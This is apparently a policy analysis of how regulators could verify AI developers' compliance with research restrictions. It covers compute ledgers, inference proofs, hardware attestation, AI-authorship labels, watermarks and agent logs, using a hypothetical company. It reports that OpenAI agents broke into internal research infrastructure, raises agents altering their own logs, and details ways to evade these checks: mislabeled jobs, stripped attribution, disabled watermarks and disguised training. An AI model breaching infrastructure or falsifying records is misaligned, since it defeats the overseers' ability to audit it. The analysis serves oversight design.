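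Electricity use gives a rough check on the total computing power. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts. The rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so a million chips at full load would use around 1.4 gigawatts. An electricity meter could expose an undeclared building full of chips. It would be little help in finding a few thousand extra chips in a declared building, because cooling uses more power on hot days.

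Developers own several generations of chips, and a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one. An inspector would have to convert chip-hours into a common unit. Otherwise a company could declare its old chips for research, use its new ones for something else and still balance its ledger.

The figures for training and experiments come from the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips and records who asked for them, how many and for how long. These records can confirm that a company has obeyed a restriction. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into internal research infrastructure in July. OpenAI also cut one class of chip allocation by 59 percent. An inspector with these records could have confirmed both. Agent use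 kept rising, so the inspector would have needed separate figures for reinforcement learning and internal inference.

A scheduler's weakness is that whoever submits a job usually also labels it. If a Norvane researcher labels a prohibited project "evaluation", the chip-hours will still be correct and the ledger will still balance.

### How developers divide their compute

Research experiments may be the hardest use of compute to check and also one of the largest. Epoch AI estimated in 2025, from public reports of spending, that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to running models for users. Only a minority of the research money paid for the final training runs of released models. Most of it went to experiments and other work that nobody outside the company could see. The estimate predates the heavy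 use of agents, but it suggests that a company could most easily hide prohibited research among its thousands of declared experiments.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, two of which track how a company uses and pays for compute. One is the distribution of compute across training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. A shift towards internal inference could mean that agents are doing more of the research, especially if customer use is growing more slowly. Norvane's internal inference uses 17 percent as much compute as its customer inference. If both doubled, the company might simply have grown, but if only internal inference doubled, the ratio would rise to 34 percent and a regulator would want to know why.

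The ratio can mislead in both directions. It falls if engineers make the internal model run on less computing power, even when agents are doing more work, and it rises if customers leave for a competitor. Companies also categorize their jobs differently from one another. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automated classifier to tag the jobs that staff submit to a cluster and another to tag their conversations with agents. A regulator that wanted to compare companies would have to give them all the same categories.

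Chan and colleagues rate this metric as highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and how productively it uses them. Many frontier developers stopped disclosing the compute used for pretraining in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore propose confidential reports to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. A government could use such totals to follow the trend, but not to enforce a limit on one company.

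Chan and colleagues also propose tracking the capital share, the part of research spending that goes to compute:

capital share = compute costs for research and development ÷ total research and development spending × 100

If AI takes over work that people used to do, spending should shift from salaries to compute, and the capital share should rise. This share is easier to collect than the distribution, because companies already record these costs for budgets and taxes. But at a frontier developer it may hardly change. Suppose Norvane spends $11.2 billion a year on research compute and $3 billion on salaries and everything else, a capital share of 78.9 percent. If it bought another $1.2 billion of compute to double its internal inference, the share would rise only to 80.5 percent. A larger training run or higher chip prices could cause the same increase.

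### A hidden group of 100 researchers

OpenAI has published the spending rate needed to estimate roughly how precise a ledger would have to be to reveal a prohibited project. In October 2026, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day. That figure is based on list prices, the prices an outside customer would pay, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

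Everything else in this example is invented. Norvane has a compute budget of $20 billion and 1,000 researchers, who use agents at OpenAI's median rate every day of the year. They use about $876 million of computing power a year, or 4.4 percent of the budget. An inspector would be very unlikely to miss that much. But if only 100 of the researchers work on a prohibited project, those 100 use $87.6 million, or about 0.4 percent.

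In Norvane's ledger, 0.4 percent is about 9.5 million chip-hours a quarter. The unexplained remainder is 43 million, more than four times what the group would use. Without anyone falsifying records, the project could be part of that remainder, along with failed jobs, chips waiting for installation and work that two systems recorded differently.

The true share could be even smaller, because Norvane pays the cost of running the model rather than the list price. If that cost is half the list price, the group's share is only 0.2 percent. Even a small share can pay for a lot of research. Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors used roughly $18,000 of compute, so $87.6 million would pay for nearly 4,900 projects of that size.

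Other assumptions make the group easier to find. Agent use is very uneven. According to OpenAI, a researcher at the 90th percentile in August used more than $7,000 worth of agent time a day, roughly ten times the median. By November, Udinmwen was reporting up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. A hundred people working at that rate would use 4.2 percent of Norvane's budget, almost as much as 1,000 median researchers. A secret project might well attract heavy users. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent in OpenAI's survey of 101 people would have traded 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

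The example will also soon be out of date. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson found that researchers' use had recently been growing at that rate. After two more doublings, the 100 researchers would use about 1.8 percent of the same budget. Norvane's budget would probably grow too, though perhaps not fourfold in two months.

An inspector can make the ledger more precise by keeping a separate one for each cluster of chips. The hidden group needs about 4,400 chips running nonstop, which would be hard to notice among a million but would make up almost 9 percent of a cluster of 50,000. Comparing several quarters also helps, because honest errors should sometimes make the remainder too large and sometimes too small, while a hidden project only adds to it. Norvane's best response would be to move the project from the remainder into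 a declared line, so the inspector also has to check what the declared chips were doing.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference put different loads on a data center. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results over the network, often for weeks. Power use rises and falls in the same rhythm, and the network carries heavy traffic between all the chips. For inference, a much smaller group of chips usually holds a full copy of the model and answers requests independently of other groups. The load follows demand, so it may fall at night. Chips generating text one piece at a time also spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory, which uses less power than continuous calculation.

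An inspector could learn a good deal from power meters, network counters and chip telemetry, the data that chips report about their own activity. If a developer declared that 50,000 chips were serving customers, but their network traffic peaked together every few seconds all night, the developer would probably be training a model on them. Meters on the cables between groups of chips could provide such evidence without revealing any prompts or code.

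Data center operators already collect these measurements to keep their machines running, but researchers are still working on a classifier that a determined company couldn't fool. In 2022, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released labelled monitoring logs from its own supercomputer so that others could build and compare classifiers. The people using that computer had no reason to disguise their jobs. A company under a ban could disguise training by running meaningless calculations to smooth out its power use, or by using a training method that needs less communication between chips.

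Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, even for an honest company. The model first produces many attempts at a task, which is inference, and software then scores them and adjusts the parameters. Chips that produce the attempts can look as if they were serving customers. Small experiments are also hard to detect, because a run on eight chips has none of the network traffic that reveals a run on 20,000. An inspector can use these signals to find an undeclared flagship model, but they are weak evidence about the many small experiments that research agents run.

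### Re-running declared inference

When Norvane declares that a group of chips was running N-4, an inspector can check this by repeating a sample of the work. The company saves each job's inputs and outputs, and at the time of the job it sends the inspector a short fingerprint of that record so that it can't rewrite the record later. The inspector picks some jobs at random, runs them again on a trusted computer and compares the results.

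The comparison is complicated because the same model can give slightly different numbers on different chips, or even on the same chip when it handles several requests at once. These small rounding differences can change a word in the output and everything after it. Existing software can force identical results and seems to slow the model by only a few percent, although the slowdown could be larger on the systems of the largest developers.

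The alternative is a fingerprint that tolerates small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes its fingerprint from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. The checker feeds the finished text back through the model and tests whether the activations are close enough to the recorded ones. This is faster than producing the text, because the checker already has all the words and can process them together. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. The software works today, but Ong and colleagues designed it for customers who suspect an inference provider of substituting another model. A frontier developer facing a large legal risk would have more money and time than such a provider to look for a way around it.

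Re-running takes little computing power because only a small random sample of jobs is needed. If 1 percent of the recorded jobs are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. So Norvane could not easily hide secret training by recording fake customer requests for the chips it used.

But suppose the hidden group's agents run on N-4, and Norvane records their work as customer service. Their 9.5 million chip-hours make up about 1.25 percent of that line, so a sample of 300 jobs would almost certainly include some of theirs. When the inspector re-ran those jobs, the outputs would match perfectly, because N-4 did produce them. To discover that the recorded customer is false, the inspector would have to trace each sampled job to an account and a bill, which is harder for free users.

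### Proving which model produced an output

Another drawback of re-running is that the trusted computer needs a copy of the model, and a frontier developer will be reluctant to let its most valuable secret leave its premises. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof offers a way around this by letting one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one exact set of parameters. It can then attach a proof to an output, and anyone can check that those parameters produced it.

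Such proofs were far too slow until recently. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026), Pal, Zahran and colleagues looked for a method that needed less computation because zero-knowledge proofs still took thousands of times as long as ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from two universities and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists compliance with "AI pacing requirements" as a possible use. Such compliance would include checking that a company's chips serve only approved models.

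Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. A single H100 produced proofs for about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

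A proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as the inference itself, so proving every request would be too expensive for any company. An inspector would need only a sample. If Norvane had to prove one request in every 10,000, chosen at random after the work was done, its inference costs would rise by slightly less than 1 percent. Norvane would have to keep every prompt and output until the inspector had chosen which requests to check, but N-4's parameters would never leave its computers.

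Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress". It wrote the main security guarantees as machine-checked proofs, but it doesn't promise that its paper, the machine-checked version and the running code all match. Pogorelec notes that someone still has to compare them by hand.

Even a flawless version would let Norvane prove only that N-4 produced a particular output, not that N-5 produced nothing. An undeclared model has no commitment, and no inspector will ask for proofs of outputs that appear in no record. Norvane could provide a valid proof for every sampled request to N-4 while N-5 designed experiments in another building. The proofs are useful only if the inspector already trusts the ledger's total and can show that the declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

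### Hardware that resists tampering

Hardware attestation, which is separate from an executive's signed attestation, requires much less computation than a mathematical proof. A secure component takes a fingerprint of the software as a server loads it, then signs the fingerprint with a key that should never leave the component. An inspector can compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program. The inspector has to trust the hardware, because attestation doesn't prove mathematically what the server calculated.

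This technology is already in commercial use. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a machine its working credentials only if its fingerprint matches Google's "internal reference values". That makes sense for protecting users' data, but under a ban it would let the company decide which software was approved. A regulator would have to review the software, keep the list of accepted fingerprints itself, and check that the fingerprint covered the model's parameters, since the same approved program could otherwise run either N-4 or N-5.

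The owner of the machines is also a much stronger opponent than the hackers this hardware is mainly meant to stop. A company can open its own servers and work on them for months. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors by attaching a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory. A company with a stolen key could sign false fingerprints.

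Some researchers have therefore proposed sealed enclosures that reveal any attempt to open them, and chips that keep a secure log of their own work. For large AI data centers, these are still mostly designs and prototypes. IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, lead a consortium with industry to develop such tools, create hardware testbeds and coordinate construction of one fully verifiable data center. A regulator that had to start work tomorrow could not buy a verified data center, but it would have sales records, cloud bills, electricity meters, scheduler records and some ability to re-run samples.

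### Research and ordinary coding on the same chips

Better hardware would still not solve the main problem, which is telling prohibited work from permitted work. A coding agent like Codex reads files, changes code, runs tests and tries again whether it is repairing a shopping site or debugging its successor's training. The chips carry out the same kinds of calculation at about the same power in both cases, and a cryptographic proof would be equally valid for both. If a rule forbids only the work on training, the hardware's records would not show whether a developer had broken it.

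Patterns of use don't solve this either. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and that more than two-thirds of the researchers had daily peaks averaging at least four agents at once. Software companies that pay for agents can use them in the same way, even though such use looks nothing like a person chatting with a model.

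To learn the purpose, an inspector has to look at the work itself, including the agents' logs. The ledger can still show whether those logs are complete. Norvane reported that its agent logs for 4 to 6 February were missing. If the chips assigned to internal inference were idle on those days, the gap is probably harmless. If they were as busy as usual, three days of agents' work has no record, and the inspector knows which chips to ask about.

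A legislature could also avoid the question of purpose by capping a developer's total internal inference, whatever staff used it for. The ledger would then measure the regulated quantity directly, and Norvane's hidden group would gain nothing by describing its research as product development. But the cap would have serious drawbacks. It would also restrict safety research and ordinary programming, and engineers could get more research out of each chip-hour by making the models more efficient.

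IFP suggests a more selective approach, in which a developer that crossed a risk threshold would have incentives to move compute from the riskiest research to serving customers or making AI safer. An inspector could check a move to serving customers reasonably well, since it should bring more accounts, traffic and bills. A move to safety work would be much harder to check with a ledger, because the chip-hours would stay inside the company and look much like those of any other research.

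## Finding out which code was written by AI

Chip-hours look the same whether they go to safety research or forbidden research, but both usually produce code, and software companies keep a detailed history of their code. If inspectors can find out which changes AI wrote, they can use that history to check what the company has reported. The best evidence is a provenance record, made when the code is written, that shows which person or model produced it. Without one, inspectors can look for a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. They can also judge from the style of the code, but this is the weakest method.

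### Labels on commits

Most software companies store their code with Git, a program that keeps every earlier version. Engineers save their changes in batches called commits, each with an author, a date and a short message. When a coding agent makes a commit, it usually adds a line to the message listing itself as co-author. Claude Code includes the exact model by default, such as Claude Opus 5.5, according to the programming blog VelvetShark. At Norvane, such a line would show whether N-4 or the unreleased N-5 had worked on a change.

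Labels that credit a commit to an AI agent are usually right. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a search for commits that named an agent as author or co-author. The researchers checked 500 of them by hand and found no mistakes, which suggests an error rate below about 0.6 percent. The check could not show how many agent commits had no label.

*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that 15 to 19 percent of projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, showed traces of coding agents in October 2025. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found more than twice as much adoption in a newer sample, and strong signs that they were still missing some.

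*Agentic Much?* (2026) explains that users can switch off every trace that agents normally leave. In Claude Code, this takes one line in a settings file. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, noted that administrators could not enforce the label in OpenAI's Codex as of March, so any engineer could remove it. Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* describes central settings that users can't override. A company could use these to keep labels on or turn them off for everyone, so an inspector should ask for the settings and their history. Engineers may also lose labels unintentionally, for example by combining ten commits into one and writing a new message. Code pasted from a chat window has no label to begin with.

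Anthropic has built a way to commit AI-written code without labels. In March 2026 it accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. The code included an "undercover mode" for Anthropic employees who work on public projects. The programming blog AkitaOnRails (2026) explains that the mode prevents the agent from accidentally revealing internal information in its commits. According to *Inside Claude Code*, it also lets the agent commit files without leaving any sign that it took part. Anthropic had a reasonable motive, since a label naming an unreleased model would disclose that model. Because the mode is for public projects, it is not evidence that Anthropic hides anything in its own codebase. But any developer that makes its own agent could easily add such a feature for internal work.

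Labels can also credit AI with work it didn't do. On 16 April, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began naming the company's assistant, Copilot, as a co-author by default. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reported that the credit appeared even when AI had generated no code or the user had turned off the AI features. Microsoft reversed the change, but a false label stays in a project's history unless someone rewrites that history. An inspector who relies on a label should check which version of the tool produced it.

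### Logs and signed records

A label applies to a whole commit, which might contain 40 lines from an agent and 10 from an engineer. The agent's log is much more detailed and records the instructions it received, the files it opened and every edit it made. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave so many logs and other intermediate outputs that their work is easier to audit than the same work by a person.

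An inspector can search these logs for the text of a merged change. If Norvane merged an unlabelled 60-line function at 15:10, and N-5 had produced the same 60 lines at 14:55, then N-5 almost certainly wrote it. Proving that a person wrote something is harder. Some editors can record typing, and a function that grew over two hours of false starts and corrections looks like human work, but an engineer could retype an agent's output from a second screen.

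Companies that use several agents need a common format for recording which code AI wrote. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor, proposed one in *Agent Trace* (2026). Each record lists ranges of lines, the model used for each range and a link to the conversation that produced it. It also labels the code's origin as human, AI, mixed or unknown. To find out who wrote line 50 of a file, an inspector would use Git's "blame" command to find the last commit that changed the line, then open the record for that commit and look up the range that contains the line. Blame alone can't distinguish a person from an AI, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) notes. Cursor also specifies that if an agent writes a script that generates code, the code should still be attributed to the agent.

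Code often moves within a file or between files, so a record can include a fingerprint of the text to help an inspector follow the code. Cursor's example uses a fast type of fingerprint that does not resist deliberate forgery, so it can't prove that nobody altered the record. Cursor leaves open where companies should store the records and what should happen when engineers combine or reorder commits. In April, Thoughtworks, a consultancy, reported early interest from software teams. Classmethod's *Tracing the Lineage of AI Code with Agent Trace × Jujutsu* shows a working version for Claude Code.

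Cursor's format has no field for a signature. The open-source tool agentdiff makes similar records and signs them with a cryptographic key, so anyone can detect a later change. But if Norvane's engineers held the keys, they could sign false records, and signatures don't show whether a record is missing. A regulator could require Norvane to sign the records on a server outside the engineers' control and to submit a fingerprint of them every day.

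Many companies also sign build records, which link a finished program to the source code and tools that produced it. These records can confirm that the code an inspector read is the code that ran, though they do not identify who wrote it. Without them, Norvane could show the inspector a training program written by people and run a different one.

Newer proposals would cover the whole process. A draft standard by Birkholz and Heldt (2026), *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, combines a record of the code an agent produced with a replay of the session that produced it. In August, the Linux Foundation took on TRACE, a specification for a "tamper-resistant receipt" for an agent's activity (Infosecurity Magazine, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Neither has yet been tested against a company whose legal obligations give it a reason to cheat.

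### Watermarks

Unlike a label, which an engineer can delete without changing the code, a watermark is part of the code itself. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible token a probability. *Invisible Entropy* (2025) describes the best-known method, in which software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The software makes the green tokens somewhat more likely before the model chooses, then draws up new lists for the next token. Readers don't notice the change, but a detector with the secret key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, which should be unusually common if the model wrote the text.

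The detector turns the count into a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is how much that number typically varies by chance. With γ = 0.5 and 200 tokens, text without a watermark should have about 100 green tokens, give or take 7. Chance would produce a count of at least 130 (z ≈ 4.2) about once in 90,000 tries, and a count of at least 108 (z ≈ 1.1) about once in eight.

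Code tends to score lower because it leaves the model little choice of wording. In Python, for example, a line that begins "for i in range" almost always continues with an opening bracket. If the bracket is on the red list, a weak bias towards green tokens won't change the choice, and a strong one would break the program. Suppose the watermark makes the model choose green 80 percent of the time when it has a real choice, and the other tokens are green half the time. An essay with 100 real choices among its 200 tokens would have about 130 green tokens, while a function of the same length with 27 real choices would have about 108.

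More code makes the pattern clearer. At the same 54 percent of green tokens, z would reach 4 after about 2,500 tokens. *Is The Watermarking Of LLM-Generated Code Robust?* (2024) measured the effect on functions that averaged about 100 tokens. The detector found fewer than 30 percent of the watermarked functions when it tested them one at a time, but over 70 percent when it tested them in groups of three, with at most 1 percent false positives. Inspectors can group code this way only if they have some reason to think it all came from the same source.

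The detector can also ignore tokens where the model had no real choice. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposed this for code, counting a token only if the model's uncertainty was above a threshold. In the example above, the detector would score only the 27 real choices. About 22 of them would be green, so z would rise from 1.1 to about 3.3. But the detector needs a language model to estimate how much choice there was at each step. *MorphMark* (2025) reports the widest gap between marked and unmarked code from combining adaptive watermark strength with lower weights for predictable tokens.

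False positives will be more common in real code than the odds of one in 90,000 suggest. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that this kind of score produces more false positives than the theory predicts. The formula also treats every token as independent, but programmers repeat themselves. If someone writes the same pair of tokens 20 times and the second happens to be green, the detector counts 20 green tokens as separate evidence when they all result from the same chance event. An inspector should therefore measure the false positive rate on code that the company's engineers wrote before they had agents.

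Engineers can weaken a watermark by renaming variables or by having a model that doesn't watermark its output rewrite the code. The larger problem is that the company runs the model and can leave the watermark out. An inspector could have Norvane's N-5 write new code and check it for the watermark, but Norvane might keep a copy of the model without watermarking for its research team. Watermarks are most useful when the company cooperates but some of its engineers don't, because an inspector can then detect code that someone pasted from a chat window without labeling it as AI-written.

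### Judging from style

A classifier trained on examples of human and AI code can estimate which kind a new piece resembles, even if the code has no label or watermark. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, built one for Python functions. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For each human function, one model described in English what the function did, and a second model wrote a new function from the description. Because the human and AI versions did the same task, the classifier had to tell them apart by how they were written. Given one function of each kind, it rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written about 96 percent of the time.

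The 2026 version of *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*, applies the method to more than 30 million public GitHub commits by 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States.

The classifier was trained on code from three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o mini, and the 96 percent is for functions made in the same way as its training examples. Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples from people and 77 models for *AICD Bench*, which tests classifiers on less familiar code. For the test of whether a person or an AI wrote the code, the classifiers were trained on solutions to programming puzzles in three languages. The scores below combine false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect classifier would get 1.

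| Code in the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Familiar language, familiar kind of program | 0.63 |
| New language, familiar kind of program | 0.42 |
| Familiar language, new kind of program | 0.20 |
| New language, new kind of program | 0.21 |

Every classifier that Orel and colleagues had trained did worse on the whole test than random guessing, which scored 0.46. The new kinds of program included research code, which an inspector at Norvane would mostly be reading. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, did better, scoring 0.62 on a sample of the same test when it reasoned step by step.

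Classifiers also do worse on code from new models. When they had to name the model family that produced the code, their average score fell from 0.15 to 0.05 for models they had not seen in training. Any classifier built outside Norvane would not have been trained on code from N-5.

The classifiers had particular trouble with code that both a person and an AI had worked on. The best one recognised 39 percent of it and called 58 percent purely AI-written. It recognised 77 percent of the purely human code, calling 7 percent AI-written and 15 percent mixed. In the test with only two categories, all the classifiers got some of the same human samples wrong, but there was no AI sample that they all got wrong. Orel and colleagues found nothing typical of AI in those human samples, and think the classifiers flagged them because they differed from the human code in the training data. Classifiers might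 therefore repeatedly mistake the work of an engineer with an unusual style for AI-written code.

An inspector could hope for better results than these, because Orel and colleagues trained fairly simple classifiers only to try out their benchmark. A regulator could require Norvane to supply samples of code written by N-5 and older code written by Norvane's engineers, and a classifier trained on those should do better. Detectors made for essays are unlikely to help, since *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested seven of them on code and they had significant difficulties.

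### Ten thousand changes

Even a flag from a much better classifier would be weak evidence against one engineer. Suppose Norvane bans AI-written code from one part of its codebase, and a classifier detects 95 percent of AI-written changes but wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written ones (its false positive rate). Engineers have submitted 10,000 changes to that part, and AI secretly wrote 1 percent of them.

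| | AI wrote it | A person wrote it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 flags are correct, so an inspector who treated every flagged change as AI-written would be wrong about two times in three. The classifier is fairly accurate, but human changes outnumber AI changes 99 to 1, so even a low error rate on them produces more false flags than correct ones. Running it again wouldn't help, because it would make the same mistakes about the same code.

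If AI had written 80 percent of the changes, the same classifier would produce 7,600 correct flags and 40 false ones. A flag would almost always be right, but the inspector would learn little from it because there was already good reason to suspect AI before the test. The absence of a flag would be less reliable, since AI would have written 400 of the 2,360 unflagged changes.

The classifier is far more useful for estimating the overall share of AI-written code, because its errors are predictable on average even when nobody knows which flags are wrong. The flagged share consists of the AI changes it detects plus the human changes it wrongly flags. Daniotti and colleagues rearranged that sum to get the true share:

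AI share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Norvane's flagged share is 2.93 percent, so the formula gives (2.93 − 2) / (95 − 2), or 1 percent. The inspector has the right total but cannot identify any of the 100 changes with confidence.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on knowing both error rates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3 percent of Norvane's human code and the inspector assumed 2 percent, the estimated AI share would be about 2 percent, twice the true figure. If AI had written 60 percent of the code, the same mistake would still give an estimate of about 60 percent. An error in the detection rate would matter more at that level. If the classifier caught only 80 percent of N-5's code and the inspector assumed 95 percent, the estimate would be about 50 percent.

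An inspector can measure the false positive rate on code written before Norvane had AI tools, and the detection rate on code from N-5's logs. Both measurements are imperfect, because people's style changes over time and engineers who read AI code all day may start to write like it.

### One change, a whole codebase and shared authorship

To establish that AI wrote a particular change, an inspector needs a reliable record, preferably an earlier log entry containing the same text. A high watermark score can also be strong evidence if the change is long enough and the inspector has measured the false positive rate. A style classifier can only suggest where to look. None of these methods can prove that a person wrote a change, because someone could have removed the label, log or watermark.

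For a whole codebase, the labels give a minimum for the share of changes written by AI, which an inspector can compare with the classifier's estimate. Suppose 62 percent of Norvane's changes have an AI label, and the classifier estimates the true share at 81 percent. If the estimate is right, AI wrote half of the unlabelled changes. The inspector could take a random sample of those and search the agent logs for the same text. If about half had a match, that would support the estimate and show that many labels were missing. If almost none did, either the classifier would be wrong or the logs would be incomplete, and the compute ledger could help show which.

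A percentage also depends on how the inspector counts shared work. N-5 might write a 60-line function, an engineer might rewrite 12 of its lines, and N-4 might later reformat all 60. Git's blame command would then credit N-4 with every line. Cursor's "mixed" type covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, so it wouldn't show who did most of the work. A regulator could require companies to record who first wrote each line and who last changed its meaning, but someone would still have to decide which edits change the meaning.

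Even a perfect record of who wrote each line would not show who decided what to write. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions of people working with Claude Code. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. A model judged who made each decision from the transcripts, and the study left out automated runs, in which people probably decide less. The commits would look the same whoever made the decisions, so an inspector would have to read the conversations to find out.

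## Finding out who ran the experiments and made the research decisions

An inspector can read those conversations only if the company kept them and can connect each one to the experiment it led to. Other records help. The job scheduler lists the account that launched each run. An experiment tracker, the software in which researchers note a run's settings and results, usually names an owner. Large training runs normally need someone's approval. But any of these records can name a person even when an agent did the work.

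### Whose account launched the run

Agents often work through the login of the engineer who started them, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that the resulting log entries often look the same as if the engineer had acted directly. Suppose Norvane's scheduler shows that one researcher launched 140 jobs between one and five in the morning. An agent may well have launched them, but researchers have long used simple scripts to launch batches of jobs overnight. The remedy is a credential that identifies both the person who authorised the work and the agent that carried it out.

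N-5 might run as 40 copies at once, and a shared account would not reveal which copy started a job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a separate identity for every copy.

Agents also hand work to other agents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records the last agent's request to an outside service but not the agent that set the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the attribution gap, where every step has a valid identity but nobody can trace the final action back to a task that a person authorised. To close the gap, each log entry needs identifiers for the whole project and for the task that led to the current one, as in the sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

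An inspector can measure how well this tracing works by calculating attribution completeness, which *Auditable Agents* defines as the share of actions with a fully recovered chain. If Norvane could trace 11,160 of its 12,400 experiments to their origin, its completeness would be 90 percent, and the inspector would not know who started the other 1,240.

If companies keep only summaries of long logs, an entry such as "the agent decided X" no longer shows whether a person had delegated the decision or the agent had made it independently, as *SARC* (2026) points out. Because agents might alter their own logs, the records should also reveal tampering and link every action to a particular agent and model version, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends.

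### One experiment from idea to result

Suppose N-6, the model Norvane is training, has stopped improving at mathematics. On 9 March 2027, a researcher tells N-5 to find the cause and fix it. N-5 lists eleven possible causes and decides to test one of them, duplicate problems in the training data. It plans 24 small training runs and launches them that afternoon. Together they use 1,920 chip-hours, just under the 2,000 that N-5 may use without approval. Overnight, N-5 stops five runs that are going badly and changes their settings. The next day it reports that removing the duplicates raises the score from 61 to 64 percent. The head of training approves the change for N-6 three minutes after opening the report.

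| Stage | Record that would reveal N-5's part | What the inspector would have without it |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Transcript in which N-5 proposes the cause | A tracker page naming the researcher as owner |
| Design | Tracker history showing that N-5 wrote the plan and nobody edited it | A plan with no clear author |
| Code | Agent log with the same text as the commit | A commit under the researcher's name |
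| Launch | Scheduler entry with N-5's own identity | An entry under the researcher's login |
| Overnight changes | Agent log with N-5's reasons for stopping five runs | Five cancelled jobs |
| Analysis | Transcript in which N-5 draws the conclusion | A report under the researcher's name |
| Approval | Times when the head of training opened and approved the report | A signature |

Under the definition in the chief executive's attestation, an agent designed this experiment, because no person wrote or changed the plan before it ran. Without the agent records, nearly all the remaining evidence would suggest that the researcher designed it, and Norvane could count the experiment as human work. Norvane's agent logs are missing between 4 and 6 February, so an inspector would have this problem with any experiment planned then.

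Transcripts are the best evidence of where an idea came from. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists had exchanged with ChatGPT. Scientists who were exploring research directions often asked the AI what to investigate. When they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. An inspector could sort Norvane's transcripts in the same way, but the transcripts would not include conversations at a whiteboard. A researcher could also take an idea from N-5 in one session and type it into a later session as their own.

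If transcripts are missing, an inspector can look for the messages and meeting notes that people usually leave when they work together. OpenAI found that posts in one of its main internal channels for technical help fell in 2026 as agents got better at troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. If a project used thousands of chip-hours and nobody asked a colleague a question about it, the inspector would have good reason to interview its supposed owner.

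### Logging all internal use

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, wants companies to log every internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards and follow up on anything worrying. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he calls this the minimum and expects companies will soon also need systems that can step in while a model is working. Adler wants to catch models that deceive their developers, but a regulator could use the same logs to find out who did the research.

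Some developers already do part of this work. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, OpenAI and Anthropic have AI monitors review transcripts of their agents' work, and people then examine what the monitors flag. Large-scale analysis is also practical. Anthropic analysed 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026). OpenAI has sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, although its figures cover "most, but not all, usage", so an inspector would want to know what the rest was.

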